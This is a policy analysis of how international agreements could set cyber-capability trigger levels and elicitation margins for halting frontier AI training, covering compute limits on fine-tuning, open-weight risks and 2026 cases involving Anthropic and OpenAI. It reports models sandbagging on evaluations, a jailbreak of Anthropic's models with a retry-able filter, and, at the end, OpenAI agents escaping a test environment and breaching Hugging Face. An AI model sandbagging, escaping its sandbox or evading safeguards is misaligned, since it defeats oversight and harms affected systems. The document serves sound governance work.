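| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, 28 May 2026 | "science-backed evaluations" | "appropriate safety margins" | Possible at any point in a model's life |
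| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, 17 April 2026 | "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" | "alert thresholds" and a "safety buffer" | When a later version shows "material increases in performance" |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | State of the art, matched to what likely attackers could do | A safety margin for missed abilities and later gains | Updated report at least every six months for a developer's most capable models, with exceptions |

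Google DeepMind sets its alert thresholds to flag that a model may reach a dangerous level "before a critical capability assessment is conducted again". The margin is therefore based on the gain expected between two tests, which is the right quantity. But when a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses it more closely and prepares a response plan, and may then raise the threshold if it judges that the model is still far from the dangerous level. An international agreement would need someone other than the developer to approve that change.

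Google also checks for a material change in ability whenever it completes a post-training run. This check would catch a case like the second Mythos Preview checkpoint, where the weights improved but the model's name stayed the same. It wouldn't catch a better scaffold written by someone outside Google, so Google relies on monitoring after release for that.

OpenAI has the same weakness. Its examples of events that call for a new assessment include enabling fine-tuning, releasing weights and adding significant features, all of which OpenAI does itself. For improvements made elsewhere, it promises only to follow the field and reassess its tests "as needed". OpenAI is vague about the size of its margins, but it clearly takes them into account when deciding whether a model's development may continue. It also records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk would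 no longer hold. A drafter could build on this by requiring developers to list specific conditions, such as a tenfold fall in the price of tokens.

Anthropic's current policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned systems, and automated research, but none for hacking, so there is no level from which to subtract a cyber margin. However, Anthropic produces its risk reports on a regular schedule, so a review can take account of a new scaffold even if Anthropic has changed nothing.

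The EU Code calls for a margin most explicitly, but it lets the developer choose the size. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which is also its public summary under the Code, describes the margins only as "appropriate". METR's (2025) sample framework, based mainly on the Code, has a section for estimated timelines to higher risk tiers. A drafter could turn such timelines into a margin measured in months.

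None of these texts gives a number for hacking, so the drafter has to supply one.

### Calculating the trigger level

The rule itself is simple:

$$T = L - G - e$$

Here $T$ is the trigger level, $L$ is the cyber threshold, $G$ is the gain expected before the next test, and $e$ is an allowance for error in the test. The elicitation margin is $G + e$. If a developer is still training the model, $G$ also has to include the gain expected from that training.

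Suppose the threshold is a 50% success rate and a finished model scores 22% with 10 million tokens per attempt. Before the next test, attackers may use ten times as many tokens, and someone may publish a better scaffold. AISI's illustrative example has a slope of 5.4 points per doubling of tokens, so ten times the tokens would add $5.4 \times \log_2 10$, or about 18 points. A better scaffold might add 13.6 points, the average gain from CyberEvolver. These estimates leave out test error for now.

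If the gains add, the trigger level is

$$50 - 18 - 13.6 \approx 18$$

The model's 22% is above that, so training halts. If the gains overlap fully, an attacker with both improvements does no better than one with the extra tokens alone. The trigger level is then $50 - 18 = 32$, and training continues.

These inputs come from different models and tasks. The slope is for an invented model on AISI's private tasks, while the scaffold gain is an average over 16 combinations of four open-weight models and three other benchmarks, one of which has two versions. Nobody has measured the two together, so the example shows how the rule works but is no basis for choosing a real trigger level.

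The decision depends on how much the gains from extra tokens and the scaffold overlap. The model needs 28 more points to reach 50%, and the extra tokens supply 18. The halt should therefore start if at least 10 of the scaffold's 13.6 points, about three-quarters of its gain, come on top of those 18. The gains probably overlap somewhat, because both improvements give the agent more chances to notice a mistake and try something else, and either one will be enough to solve some tasks. But the gains could also be larger together than apart, because an agent may need a scaffold with a better memory to use 100 million tokens without repeating itself. In that case even a trigger level of 18% would be too high.

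### Measuring what can be measured

Both improvements in the example already exist, so the tester could run the model with 100 million tokens in the better scaffold. At 20 cents per million tokens, 100 tasks with ten attempts each would cost at most about $20,000. A score of 40% would mean that the gains overlap fully on these tasks, while 54% would mean that they add and that the model is already over the threshold.

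Every improvement that the tester includes in the test moves out of $G$ and into the score, so the margin only has to cover improvements that the tester lacked the resources to include or couldn't have known about. A drafter can therefore accept a narrower margin if the rule requires a strong test. A weaker test needs a wider margin, which will sometimes halt training because of gains that a better test would have shown to be impossible.

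The allowance $e$ depends on the number of attempts per task. If a model has a 22% chance of success on each of 100 tasks, ten attempts per task give a standard error of about 1.3 points. An allowance of 2 points would then cover most unlucky low scores, and the trigger levels in the example would fall to about 16% and 30%. With a single attempt per task, the allowance would have to be about 7 points to do the same.

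Repeating each task more times doesn't remove every error. The 100 tasks are a sample of the attacks that matter, and another 100 could have been easier or harder for this model, which can add an error of up to about 4 points. Sandbagging and faulty tools also tend to push scores in the same direction on every attempt, so averaging doesn't remove their effect. OpenAI proposes that if testers can't overcome a model's sandbagging, they should use a conservative upper bound on what it would have scored without sandbagging.

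### The average gain is too small a margin

A margin equal to the average gain will often be too low, though a drafter could read "expected" in the rule to mean the average. CyberEvolver gained more than the average of 13.6 points in six of its 16 combinations, so a 13.6-point margin would have failed in those six. A margin of 17.5 points would have covered 14 of the 16, and one of about 24 points would have covered 15.

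How many cases to cover depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let $p$ be the probability that the model will cross the threshold before the next test, $H$ the harm if it does so while training continues, and $C$ the cost of a needless halt. Halting is the better choice when $pH$ is greater than $(1-p)C$, or

$$p > \frac{C}{C+H}$$

If a missed crossing would do nine times as much harm as a needless halt, training should halt once the chance of a crossing exceeds 10%. Based on the CyberEvolver results, that requires the margin of 24 points, which would lower the trigger level in the worked example to about 8% if the gains add and 26% if they overlap. If a missed crossing were only three times as harmful, a margin of about 15 points for the scaffold would be enough.

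Governments will disagree about $H$ and $C$, and 16 results from one method are a weak basis for estimating any percentile. Still, debating how often they can tolerate a late halt is more useful than debating whether the margin should be 14 points or 24. They can write the tolerable frequency into an agreement and let technical staff update the margin as new results come in.

### Points, tasks, money or months

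The examples so far use percentage points because test results are reported that way, but a point doesn't always represent the same amount of ability. Davidson and colleagues warn that a 5% improvement on one benchmark may reflect a larger gain in ability than 5% on another, and the same is true of improvements from different starting scores on a single benchmark.

When a model scores near 0%, most tasks are far out of its reach, so even a substantial improvement solves few of them. When it scores near 100%, few tasks are left to solve. For example, suppose an improvement quadruples a model's odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model that starts at 20% gains 30 points and reaches 50%, but one that starts at 2% gains only 5.5 points, to 7.5%, and one that starts at 90% gains only 7 points, to 97%.

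On average, CyberEvolver raised success from 29.5% to 43%, which multiplies the odds by about 1.8. The same factor would raise a model from 2% to only 3.5%, so adding a fixed margin of 13.6 points would assume nine times the likely gain. The two methods give similar results in the middle of the scale. Starting from 40%, the odds method predicts about 55%, and adding 13.6 points gives 54%.

Converting scores to odds does not help with a benchmark made of long attacks, because a model can get better at every step for some time before its score moves. When the score is near zero, a drafter therefore needs a second measure, such as the number of steps completed. When the score is near the top of the scale, the only remedy is harder tasks. A drafter should choose tasks so that the trigger level and the threshold both fall between about 20% and 80%.

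Counting the tasks a model passes can distinguish between models with the same average score. Suppose one model always solves 22 of 100 tasks and never solves the rest, while another solves each task 22% of the time. Both average 22%, but under Anthropic's old rule, which counted a task as passed if the model solved it in at least 10% of attempts, the first passes 22 tasks and the second passes all 100. The count depends on which tasks the tester chose, and measuring it takes many attempts per task.

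A margin stated in money is easier to relate to what a real attacker could spend. At 5.4 points per doubling of the budget, the model in the example needs about 5.2 doublings to rise from 22% to 50%. That is 36 times its original budget, or about 365 million tokens and $73 per attempt at the same price. A rule could start the halt when testers estimate that an attacker could reach 50% for less than $100. The scaffold's 13.6-point gain equals 2.5 doublings, or 5.7 times the spending. One drawback is that prices fall, so the rule needs to use prices from a fixed date or adjust automatically. Another is that 365 million tokens is far beyond the range in which AISI observed the slope.

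A margin measured in months accounts for the pace of new models better than for the improvement of old ones. Suppose the threshold is the ability to complete, with 80% reliability, hacking tasks that take an expert eight hours. At AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, the trigger level would be tasks of about 3.3 hours with six months between tests, and about 5.1 hours with three. Governments would find such a margin easy to understand, but later models exceeded the trend. On AISI's 32-step range, using ten times as many tokens also improved results as much as up to 13 months of new models did, so an attacker could use up a six-month margin immediately by spending more on tokens.

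The best trigger for a training halt is probably the number of tasks a model can solve at a stated budget. For example, the halt might start when a model succeeds in at least 10% of attempts on 30 of 100 tasks, at up to $100 per attempt. This rule accounts directly for retries and spending, so the margin only has to cover new scaffolds and further training. A margin measured in months is more useful for choosing the date of the next test.

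### Objections to any margin

Developers will object that a wide margin stops work on harmless models. A trigger level of 18% could halt training over a model that never gets past 40%, no matter who uses it. A needless halt would delay models that defenders use to find and fix flaws, and the government would be reluctant to order another.

Halting in two stages can avoid some of the drawbacks of a margin. When a model reaches a low alert level, outside testers get a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to run the expensive test with the best scaffolds and budgets available. Training stops if the model reaches the trigger level on that test, or if the developer has not given the testers what they need by the deadline. This keeps the useful part of Google's alert thresholds but prevents the developer from raising them alone. The alert still has to come early enough that continuing to train during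 this period doesn't matter.

The opposite objection is that a margin narrow enough for developers to accept will fail when it is needed. The CyberEvolver results support this, since a margin that looked reasonable on average was too small in more than a third of cases. A narrow margin is defensible only if the test is strong, the next test is soon, and the developer can still withdraw the model. Otherwise, the drafter has to widen the margin.

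Nobody can forecast techniques that don't exist yet, which is roughly why Anthropic gave up its sixfold buffer. Even a careful drafter who set a margin from METR's GPT-4 tests, where extra tokens soon stopped helping, would have allowed nothing for the far larger token budgets that later models could use.

This is a good argument against a permanent number, but not against having a margin. Setting the trigger level at the threshold also assumes a forecast, that later gains will be zero, and this is the one forecast the evidence clearly contradicts. The drafter can require testers to rerun older models every year with the newest methods and publish how much each has gained since its first test. The margin can then be adjusted to match those gains. It will still lag behind a sudden change, so the agreement should let the testing body widen it quickly and narrow it only after a review.

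Developers can also dispute any estimate, because reasonable estimates can differ widely. In the worked example, a company that wants to keep training will argue that the gains overlap fully and that its model is ten points below the trigger. Its critics will add the gains together and conclude that the model is four points above it.

The agreement can settle such disputes in advance by assuming that gains add up unless the developer shows that they overlap, using a combined run that outside testers have checked. The developer has the weights, the staff and the money, and $20,000 is trivial beside the cost of a halted training run. Anthropic accepted a similar burden under version 2.0 of its policy, which required it to show that a model was far enough from a threshold. But Anthropic also judged its own compliance, and when it found that it had not properly established its sixfold buffer,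 it decided for itself that the risk was minimal.

### Testing more often

More frequent tests reduce the gain the margin must cover. Heron, the invented model that went from 38 to 57 in a year, gained about 1.6 points a month if it improved steadily. With an allowance of 2 points for test error, yearly tests would require a trigger level of 29, so Heron's first score of 38 would have started the halt. With tests every three months, the trigger level would be about 43. Heron would have scored just under 43 in April and between 47 and 48 in July, so the halt would have started in July, a few weeks before Heron crossed 50. The developers would have had six more months of training than with yearly tests, and no model would have crossed the threshold before the halt.

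Steady improvement is the favourable case. If one new scaffold had produced all 19 points in February, Heron would have been over the threshold for about two months before the April test, unless the scaffold's release had prompted an earlier test.

Rushing tests also makes them worse. Anthropic found that its original three-month interval led teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones and over better methods. One round was three days late because the teams were improving their elicitation, and Anthropic then extended the interval to six months. A shorter interval reduces $G$ but may raise $e$, and past some point the margin stops shrinking.

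The practical compromise is to run a light automated test every month and a full test every six months, or sooner if the light one shows a jump. Google and OpenAI already combine light tests with deeper ones. The monthly test has to use the same tasks, budget and scaffold each time, or a change in the test will look like a change in the model. It should also include an extra run with a new scaffold each month, reported separately.

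### Halting when testers cannot rule out danger

OpenAI has also treated models as over a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had reached it, even without direct evidence that they had. This standard, which it applied to Astra in August 2026, puts the burden of proof on showing that a model is not dangerous.

In the worked example, a tester with no evidence that the gains overlap can't rule out a score of about 54% before the next test, so the halt starts, just as it does when the gains are added together. The standard has an advantage when a threshold can't be reduced to a score. OpenAI's threshold, for example, requires that a model could attack "many" hardened systems. A test can't easily establish that, but experts can still say whether the evidence rules it out.

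Requiring a developer to satisfy an independent body that its model is safe also changes what the developer gains from a poor test. Under a numerical trigger, careless elicitation produces a low score and lets training continue. If the body must be satisfied instead, careless elicitation leaves it unconvinced and training stops, so the developer has a reason to pay for the 100-million-token run.

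That benefit depends on who decides, because a company that judges its own doubts can defend either decision. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It responded by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. A company strictly applying OpenAI's stated practice to the same degree of doubt might have treated the threshold as crossed.

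Taken literally, the standard also has no lower limit, because nobody can prove that a model will never find a new way into a hardened network. A critic could say of almost any model that danger has not been ruled out. The drafter needs to specify a degree of confidence, a class of attacker and a period. For example, the rule could require independent testers to be 90% confident that no group spending less than $1 million could get the model over the threshold within six months. To apply such a rule, testers again have to estimate later gains, and they need a margin to do it.

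The two standards work better together. A numerical trigger gives inspectors something to check and stops a company from explaining away a bad result. A separate power to halt training, used when independent testers can't rule out the model reaching the threshold, covers sandbagging, broken tests and techniques that appeared too late to be included in the margin. Training would stop when either condition was met and resume only after a full test had cleared both.

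## Deciding what the halt covers once a model is released

A trigger level sets when a halt starts, but not what has to stop. Suppose a released model called Heron reaches that level. Its developer could cancel the larger model it was about to train and use the same chips and staff to improve Heron. Whether that breaks the agreement depends on how the agreement defines terms such as "training".

### Whether fine-tuning counts as training

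The most detailed wording so far is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The researchers, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, want to stop AI that could destroy humanity. Hacking is only one of their concerns, but anyone drafting a cyber threshold can borrow their definitions.

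They define a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", meaning its weights, and they list fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as examples. Under that definition, anyone who fine-tunes Heron is training it. The draft then sets three limits, counted in arithmetic operations per run:

- Above $10^{22}$ operations, a developer must report the run in advance and get written approval from US and Chinese inspectors.
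- Above $10^{23}$, the draft bans post-training, which includes any training of a model that existed before the agreement.
- Above $10^{24}$, it bans all training, apart from exemptions for uses such as medical technology.

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit training by what the resulting model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. A halt at a cyber threshold therefore needs a test score to start it and a compute limit to set which runs developers may not begin.

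The draft's limit on post-training would stop a company from using its whole data centre to improve an old model, but it would still allow many of the low-compute improvements that make a margin necessary. The open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ and $5 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train, so the draft would allow further training worth 2% or more of the original run. Fine-tuning in Davidson and colleagues' review typically took less than 1%. For a model trained with $10^{26}$ operations, the limit is 0.1%, about the share that Toolformer needed to beat a much larger model.

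The fine-tuning limit is also easier to break in secret than the limit on new models. The draft lets people keep up to 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of these chips, at half their top speed, take 7.3 days to perform $10^{22}$ operations and two years to perform $10^{24}$. At that rate, a small group could pass the fine-tuning limit of $10^{23}$ operations after 73 days, using only chips it doesn't have to declare.

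Much smaller jobs also matter, such as training a model on 33 of its own successful runs. That is on the scale of eight hours on one H100, or about $3 \times 10^{19}$ operations, about 1/350 of the amount a developer has to report. Any compute limit low enough to cover such a job would also cover students and hobbyists.

If the limit applies only to each run, a developer could do five runs of $9 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP in a row, so it should apply to the total training that a model and its descendants have had since the halt began. The agreement should also state how to count reinforcement learning, where much of the computing can go into letting the model attempt tasks. If inspectors counted only the computing used to adjust the weights, a developer could do far more training than the limit appears to allow.

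### A definition that includes easy modifications

An American bill would instead permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause "advanced AI development" until a federal regulator has set safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on September 3, 2026, and it has not become law. Their announcement cited the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, according to *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026).

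In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar define a superintelligent system partly as one that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities at or above the human level across many tasks. Their summary contains no compute figure. If a cyber threshold used the definition's wording, Heron could have crossed it in January, when it scored 38, provided the changes that raised its score to 57 were easy to make.

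That wording elegantly builds the elicitation margin into the definition, but the definition then depends heavily on what "easily" means. Raising the token budget tenfold is easy for anyone with the money. Writing a much better scaffold is hard, but once somebody publishes one, everyone can easily use it, so the legal status of an unchanged model could shift as soon as that happens. A drafter could replace "easily" with a limit on cost and time, such as "for less than $1 million within six months".

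Other proposals leave finished models out. In March 2026, Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the US Senate, which would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passes safety legislation. A moratorium on construction alone wouldn't prevent a company from fine-tuning Heron on chips it already has.

### When an old model crosses late

Suppose no halt is in force when the outside team reports Heron's result of 57. The drafter has to decide whether that result stops the training of newer models.

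Developers can reasonably object to it. They trained nothing dangerous that day, and stopping their work doesn't make Heron any safer. A campaigner who wanted a halt could also pay a team to improve an old model until it crossed the threshold.

But a late crossing is also evidence about newer models. Whatever raised Heron's score will usually raise a stronger model's score too, and in the AI Security Institute's tests, newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones. If a new scaffold raises Heron's score from 38 to 57, a newer model that scored 45 with the old scaffold would probably score over 50 with the new one. The main exception is a method that helps only Heron, such as fine-tuning it on tasks very similar to the test.

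A workable rule would start with outside testers repeating the result. If they confirm it, developers would pause training that builds on any newer model until the testers have tried the method on that model too. The next step should depend on how the old model, Heron, was released. If Heron is hosted, its developer can withdraw it, and training can resume once the newer models are shown to be below the trigger level. If Heron's weights are public, attackers keep it, so the halt should last until defenders have had time to fix what it can exploit, since a stronger model would only add to their work.

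Scher and colleagues designed their treaty to stop training before any finished model can cause a catastrophe. Once one can, they argue, governments have to control its use as well as further training, which requires more invasive measures. Sanders and Casar would have a new federal agency monitor leading models "at all stages of the lifecycle". The agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, including carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, though a developer can remove these only from the copies it controls.

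### Scaffold research and large-scale use

The draft treaty is inconsistent about scaffolds. Its definition of methods for creating advanced models excludes "methods that do not change the parameters of a trained model, such as prompting". Its list of restricted research covers better ways to train general-purpose systems, but in their notes on that list, Scher and colleagues extend the ban to better algorithms for inference (running a finished model). So the treaty could be read as either allowing or banning CyberEvolver.

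The draft also exempts research on specific applications that doesn't advance general abilities. That exemption makes sense in a treaty about superintelligence, but it works against a cyber threshold because it might cover a scaffold that does nothing except break into networks.

Scaffolds for large groups of agents show what such an exemption could allow. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its models look for flaws in 15 open-source programs. Agents working separately found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens, or about 310,000 per flaw. Agents that shared information found 266 using 27 million tokens, or about 100,000 per flaw. Coordination produced most of the increase in flaws found, and it involved no training.

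The table compares how three texts would treat a released model.

| Text | What starts the restriction | Further training of an old model | Scaffolds and use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, Scher and colleagues | The treaty's entry into force | Banned above $10^{23}$ operations per run | Use allowed; wording on scaffold research conflicts |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, sponsors' summary | Passage of the law | No compute limit; the pause covers "advanced AI development" | Monitoring throughout a model's life |
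| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | A model that reaches Critical | "Further development" stops | Tools count towards the threshold |

Since a general ban on better scaffolds isn't realistic, the drafter could restrict scaffold research only at the companies under the halt. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough for inspectors to interview, and also propose placing auditors inside high-risk organisations. An agreement could forbid those companies from building hacking scaffolds except for use by testers or in approved defensive work. Outsiders would still write their own, so the margin would have to allow for those.

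Large-scale use is easier to regulate than small-scale use. A developer can see when a customer is running a thousand hacking agents on a hosted model, and regulators could require the developer to report it. With an open-weight model, inspectors would have to work out what privately owned chips are doing. Scher and colleagues warn that checking whether someone is creating a new model is much easier than checking that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work.

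### What a developer can still do with a hosted model

If Heron runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can respond to each cause of a late crossing. It can retest Heron to see whether the score is rising. If the cause is extra computing time, the developer can limit how many tokens one customer uses for security work. If the cause is further training, the developer can close its fine-tuning service or screen the examples that customers upload.

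A new scaffold is harder to stop because it usually runs on the customer's computer. The developer can withhold its own tools, such as web search or a place to run code, but a customer can supply others. The developer still sees the text passing in both directions, so it can look for signs of an attack. For its Fable 5 model, Anthropic began keeping customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get around the safeguards. Anthropic admits in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that this policy does real harm to its relations with customers.

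Access tiers let the developer limit the most capable version to people it has vetted, as OpenAI did with Astra. They work only if the developer knows who its users are before a crisis starts. The last resort is to withdraw the model, as the US government forced Anthropic to do in June 2026.

### The order of June 12, 2026

At 5:21 pm on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department about its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to them, including its own foreign employees in the United States. It had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone within hours.

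Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows temporary controls on new technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The government gave this risk as its reason, but Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the concern.

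The dispute behind the letter was about a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both accounts. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a jailbreak that made a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor, previously known flaws, and that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find them too.

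On June 26, the department exempted some trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff from the controls on Mythos 5, but Fable 5 stayed unavailable. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access to both models on July 1, as it announced in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic redeploys Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US lifts export curbs*. An attacker could still get through by retrying, so the filter depends on monitoring that detects repeated attempts.

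The order is useful to drafters because it showed that a developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours, even one with hundreds of millions of users. It is otherwise a poor template. It set no score at which access would be restored, and other government agencies did not review it. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that no such review was necessary, S&P Global (2026) reports. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), members of Congress asked who would decide whether to restore access and whether other developers would receive similar orders. A threshold agreement should answer both questions in advance.

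The order also restricted access but not training. Anthropic could have kept training a stronger model, although Rozenshtein warned that a ban on foreign employees might exclude some of the researchers it needed to fix the problem. Withdrawing a model and halting training are separate powers, so an agreement meant to allow both has to include each of them.

The order's legal basis was also uncertain. Mayer Brown notes that the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and that a bill then before Congress would have given the department authority over remote access. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but says it should do so through a process set by law and "grounded in technical facts".

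### Why nobody can recall open weights

None of these measures works on a model whose weights are public. The developer can delete its own copy and ask websites to take down theirs, but anyone who has already downloaded the weights can keep running the model offline. The developer has no accounts to close and no server on which to monitor requests.

Scher and colleagues accept that people will keep using models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than $10^{24}$ operations, and had released the weights of many of them. The draft treaty is meant only to stop people from making large modifications to these models, which takes many chips.

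An open-weight model therefore needs a much wider margin. In the formula $T = L - G - e$, a hosted model's $G$ covers the gain expected before the next test, because the developer can act on the result. For an open-weight model, $G$ has to cover every gain for as long as attackers will use the model. If Heron gained another 19 points in its second year, the limit for releasing its weights would be 10, given a threshold of 50 and a 2-point allowance for error, compared with a trigger of 29 for yearly tests. A rule that strict would block most capable open models, so governments would probably choose a shorter period and accept more risk.

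### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A developer can reduce the guesswork by attacking its own model before release, as OpenAI did in 2025 with gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model in years. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could train the model further but could not build one like it from scratch.

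They first used reinforcement learning to reward the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero. They then trained it to hack on 264 capture-the-flag tasks, giving it a command line and a web browser but blocking sites that contained solutions. They held professional-level tasks back for the final test, which also included five small cyber ranges.

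The hacking training improved the model's performance very little. Its score on the professional tasks rose slightly, but within the margin of error. On the cyber ranges, every model in the comparison scored zero unless it received hints. The tuned model scored no higher on any hacking test than o3, an earlier OpenAI model that was itself below High. Other methods, including training on another model's successful attempts, added no more than four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of the professional tasks at least once.

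They suggest several reasons. The original model never refused the hacking tasks, so removing refusals didn't help. The browser helped in only 4% of cases. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early, which gpt-oss had already received a lot of training to correct.

This is the best public evidence that later fine-tuning of an open model may add little to its hacking ability. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour and the chip speed Scher and colleagues assume, $1 million would buy about $1.8 \times 10^{24}$ operations. That is 18 times their limit on post-training. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, but a run at a tenth of that speed would still exceed the limit. The draft treaty would therefore ban fine-tuning on this scale, though in this case it would have added little to the model's hacking ability.

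This result still comes from one 2025 model, tested by a company that wanted to release it. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was small and included no examples of real zero-day flaws, and that their scaffolds were simple. A better scaffold or a larger token budget can also sometimes keep a model from using its time poorly or giving up too early. The result therefore suggests that fine-tuning can add only a little to a model's cyber capability, but the limit is much less certain for everything else people can do with a downloaded model.

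"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" also compares gpt-oss with models that were already available, and finds that it added little risk. The paper warns against relying on that comparison alone, because a series of releases could reach High or Critical even if each is only slightly better than the last. A rule for open weights should compare each model with the threshold itself.

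### How soon open models follow

There is little time before an open model matches a dangerous closed one. The AI Security Institute estimates that open models lag by 4 to 7 months, based on two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. In an analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts the later GLM-5.3 at 6 to 7 months behind on a different measure, so it isn't clear that the gap is still shrinking.

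GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July 2026. If the AI Security Institute's estimate holds, an open model as good at hacking would appear between November 2026 and February 2027. Halting only the closed developers would not delay that model.

Lower prices may shorten the gap further. Albert Ziegler of XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, told Johnson that cheaper models can "leapfrog the big frontier model" because users can afford to run them for longer. He said that six months earlier, an open model would have got lost on a long task. XBOW has a commercial interest in the claim, and DeepSeek V4-Pro's weak result on the 32-step range shows that extra time doesn't always help.

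Governments can test open models too. On July 23, 2026, the AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One test, ExploitBench, measures how often a model can turn a given software flaw into a complete working attack. Such joint testing could become part of an international agreement, but it needs to happen before release, because once the weights are public, neither government can respond to a bad result as the United States did in June.

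### Whether inspectors can verify a fine-tuning limit

Post-training needs fewer chips than pre-training and can look like ordinary use of a model from outside a data centre, so critics can reasonably ask why any government would trust a limit on it.

With 2025 methods, chips have to exchange far more data to train a model than to run one, so Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors could require connections between chips that are fast enough for use but too slow for training. Their proposal also includes cameras, power measurements and on-site inspectors, who could rerun a sample of the declared work to check it. If doubt remained, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

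Reinforcement learning weakens the first of these checks, because letting a model attempt thousands of tasks is mostly ordinary use. A developer could collect the attempts on hardware with slow connections and adjust the weights on a small amount of hardware with fast ones. Inspectors would need access to the developer's code and data to see what happens to the attempts afterwards.

The limit would also need to fall over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability drops to a third each year. If post-training improved as quickly, then to stay equally strict, a limit of $10^{23}$ operations would have to fall after two years to about $1.1 \times 10^{22}$, barely above the reporting level. Under the draft, the head of the treaty's technical body can lower a limit immediately for 30 days, after which both the United States and China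 have to agree.

These weaknesses are a good reason not to rely on a fine-tuning limit for small runs, but the gpt-oss result makes that gap more tolerable. A limit that catches only large runs at the leading companies would still be worth having, as long as the margin covers the other runs.

### The cost to defenders

Defenders use the same abilities as attackers. Anthropic says the supposed jailbreak of Fable 5 was essentially a request for the model to read some code and fix its flaws. A company securing its own product would make the same request. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

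That objection applies more strongly to withdrawing models than to halting training. A halt leaves defenders with every model they already use. Neither they nor attackers get the next one, which gives software makers more time to fix flaws that existing models can find. A halt does more harm than good only if defenders would have benefited more from the next model than attackers would, or if attackers can get a similar model from a developer outside the halt.

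Access tiers can reduce the harm done by a withdrawal. When the government relaxed its order on June 26, American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure were the first to get Mythos 5 back. But a list of trusted partners favours large organisations with good government contacts and leaves out small software makers and most foreign ones, whose products attackers can exploit just as easily. The agreement should give them a way to apply for access.

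Limits on fine-tuning create a harder conflict, because training a model to find flaws for defenders also makes it better at finding them for attackers. The draft treaty does not restrict training runs below $10^{22}$ operations, so a company could still tune a model on its own code. It also allows exemptions for larger runs that its technical body considers safe, and a drafter could add one for defensive security. That exemption should apply only to hosted models, and outside testers should compare the improved model with the trigger level before any customer gets access.

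## How OpenAI's cyber threshold worked with its Astra model in 2026

OpenAI faced many of these choices in August 2026, when its Critical threshold delayed work on a model for the first time. It paused some of its work on the model, Astra, on August 7 and released it on September 3. OpenAI published several updates in between, which show drafters what started the pause, what it covered and what ended it.

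### Two pauses with different causes

A security breach, not the threshold, caused the first pause. In July, OpenAI models taking a hacking test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI found evidence of its agents' involvement on July 20. It then stopped research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI reported that it also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. That pause covered some of Astra's training. If it began on July 20, it ended around August 3.

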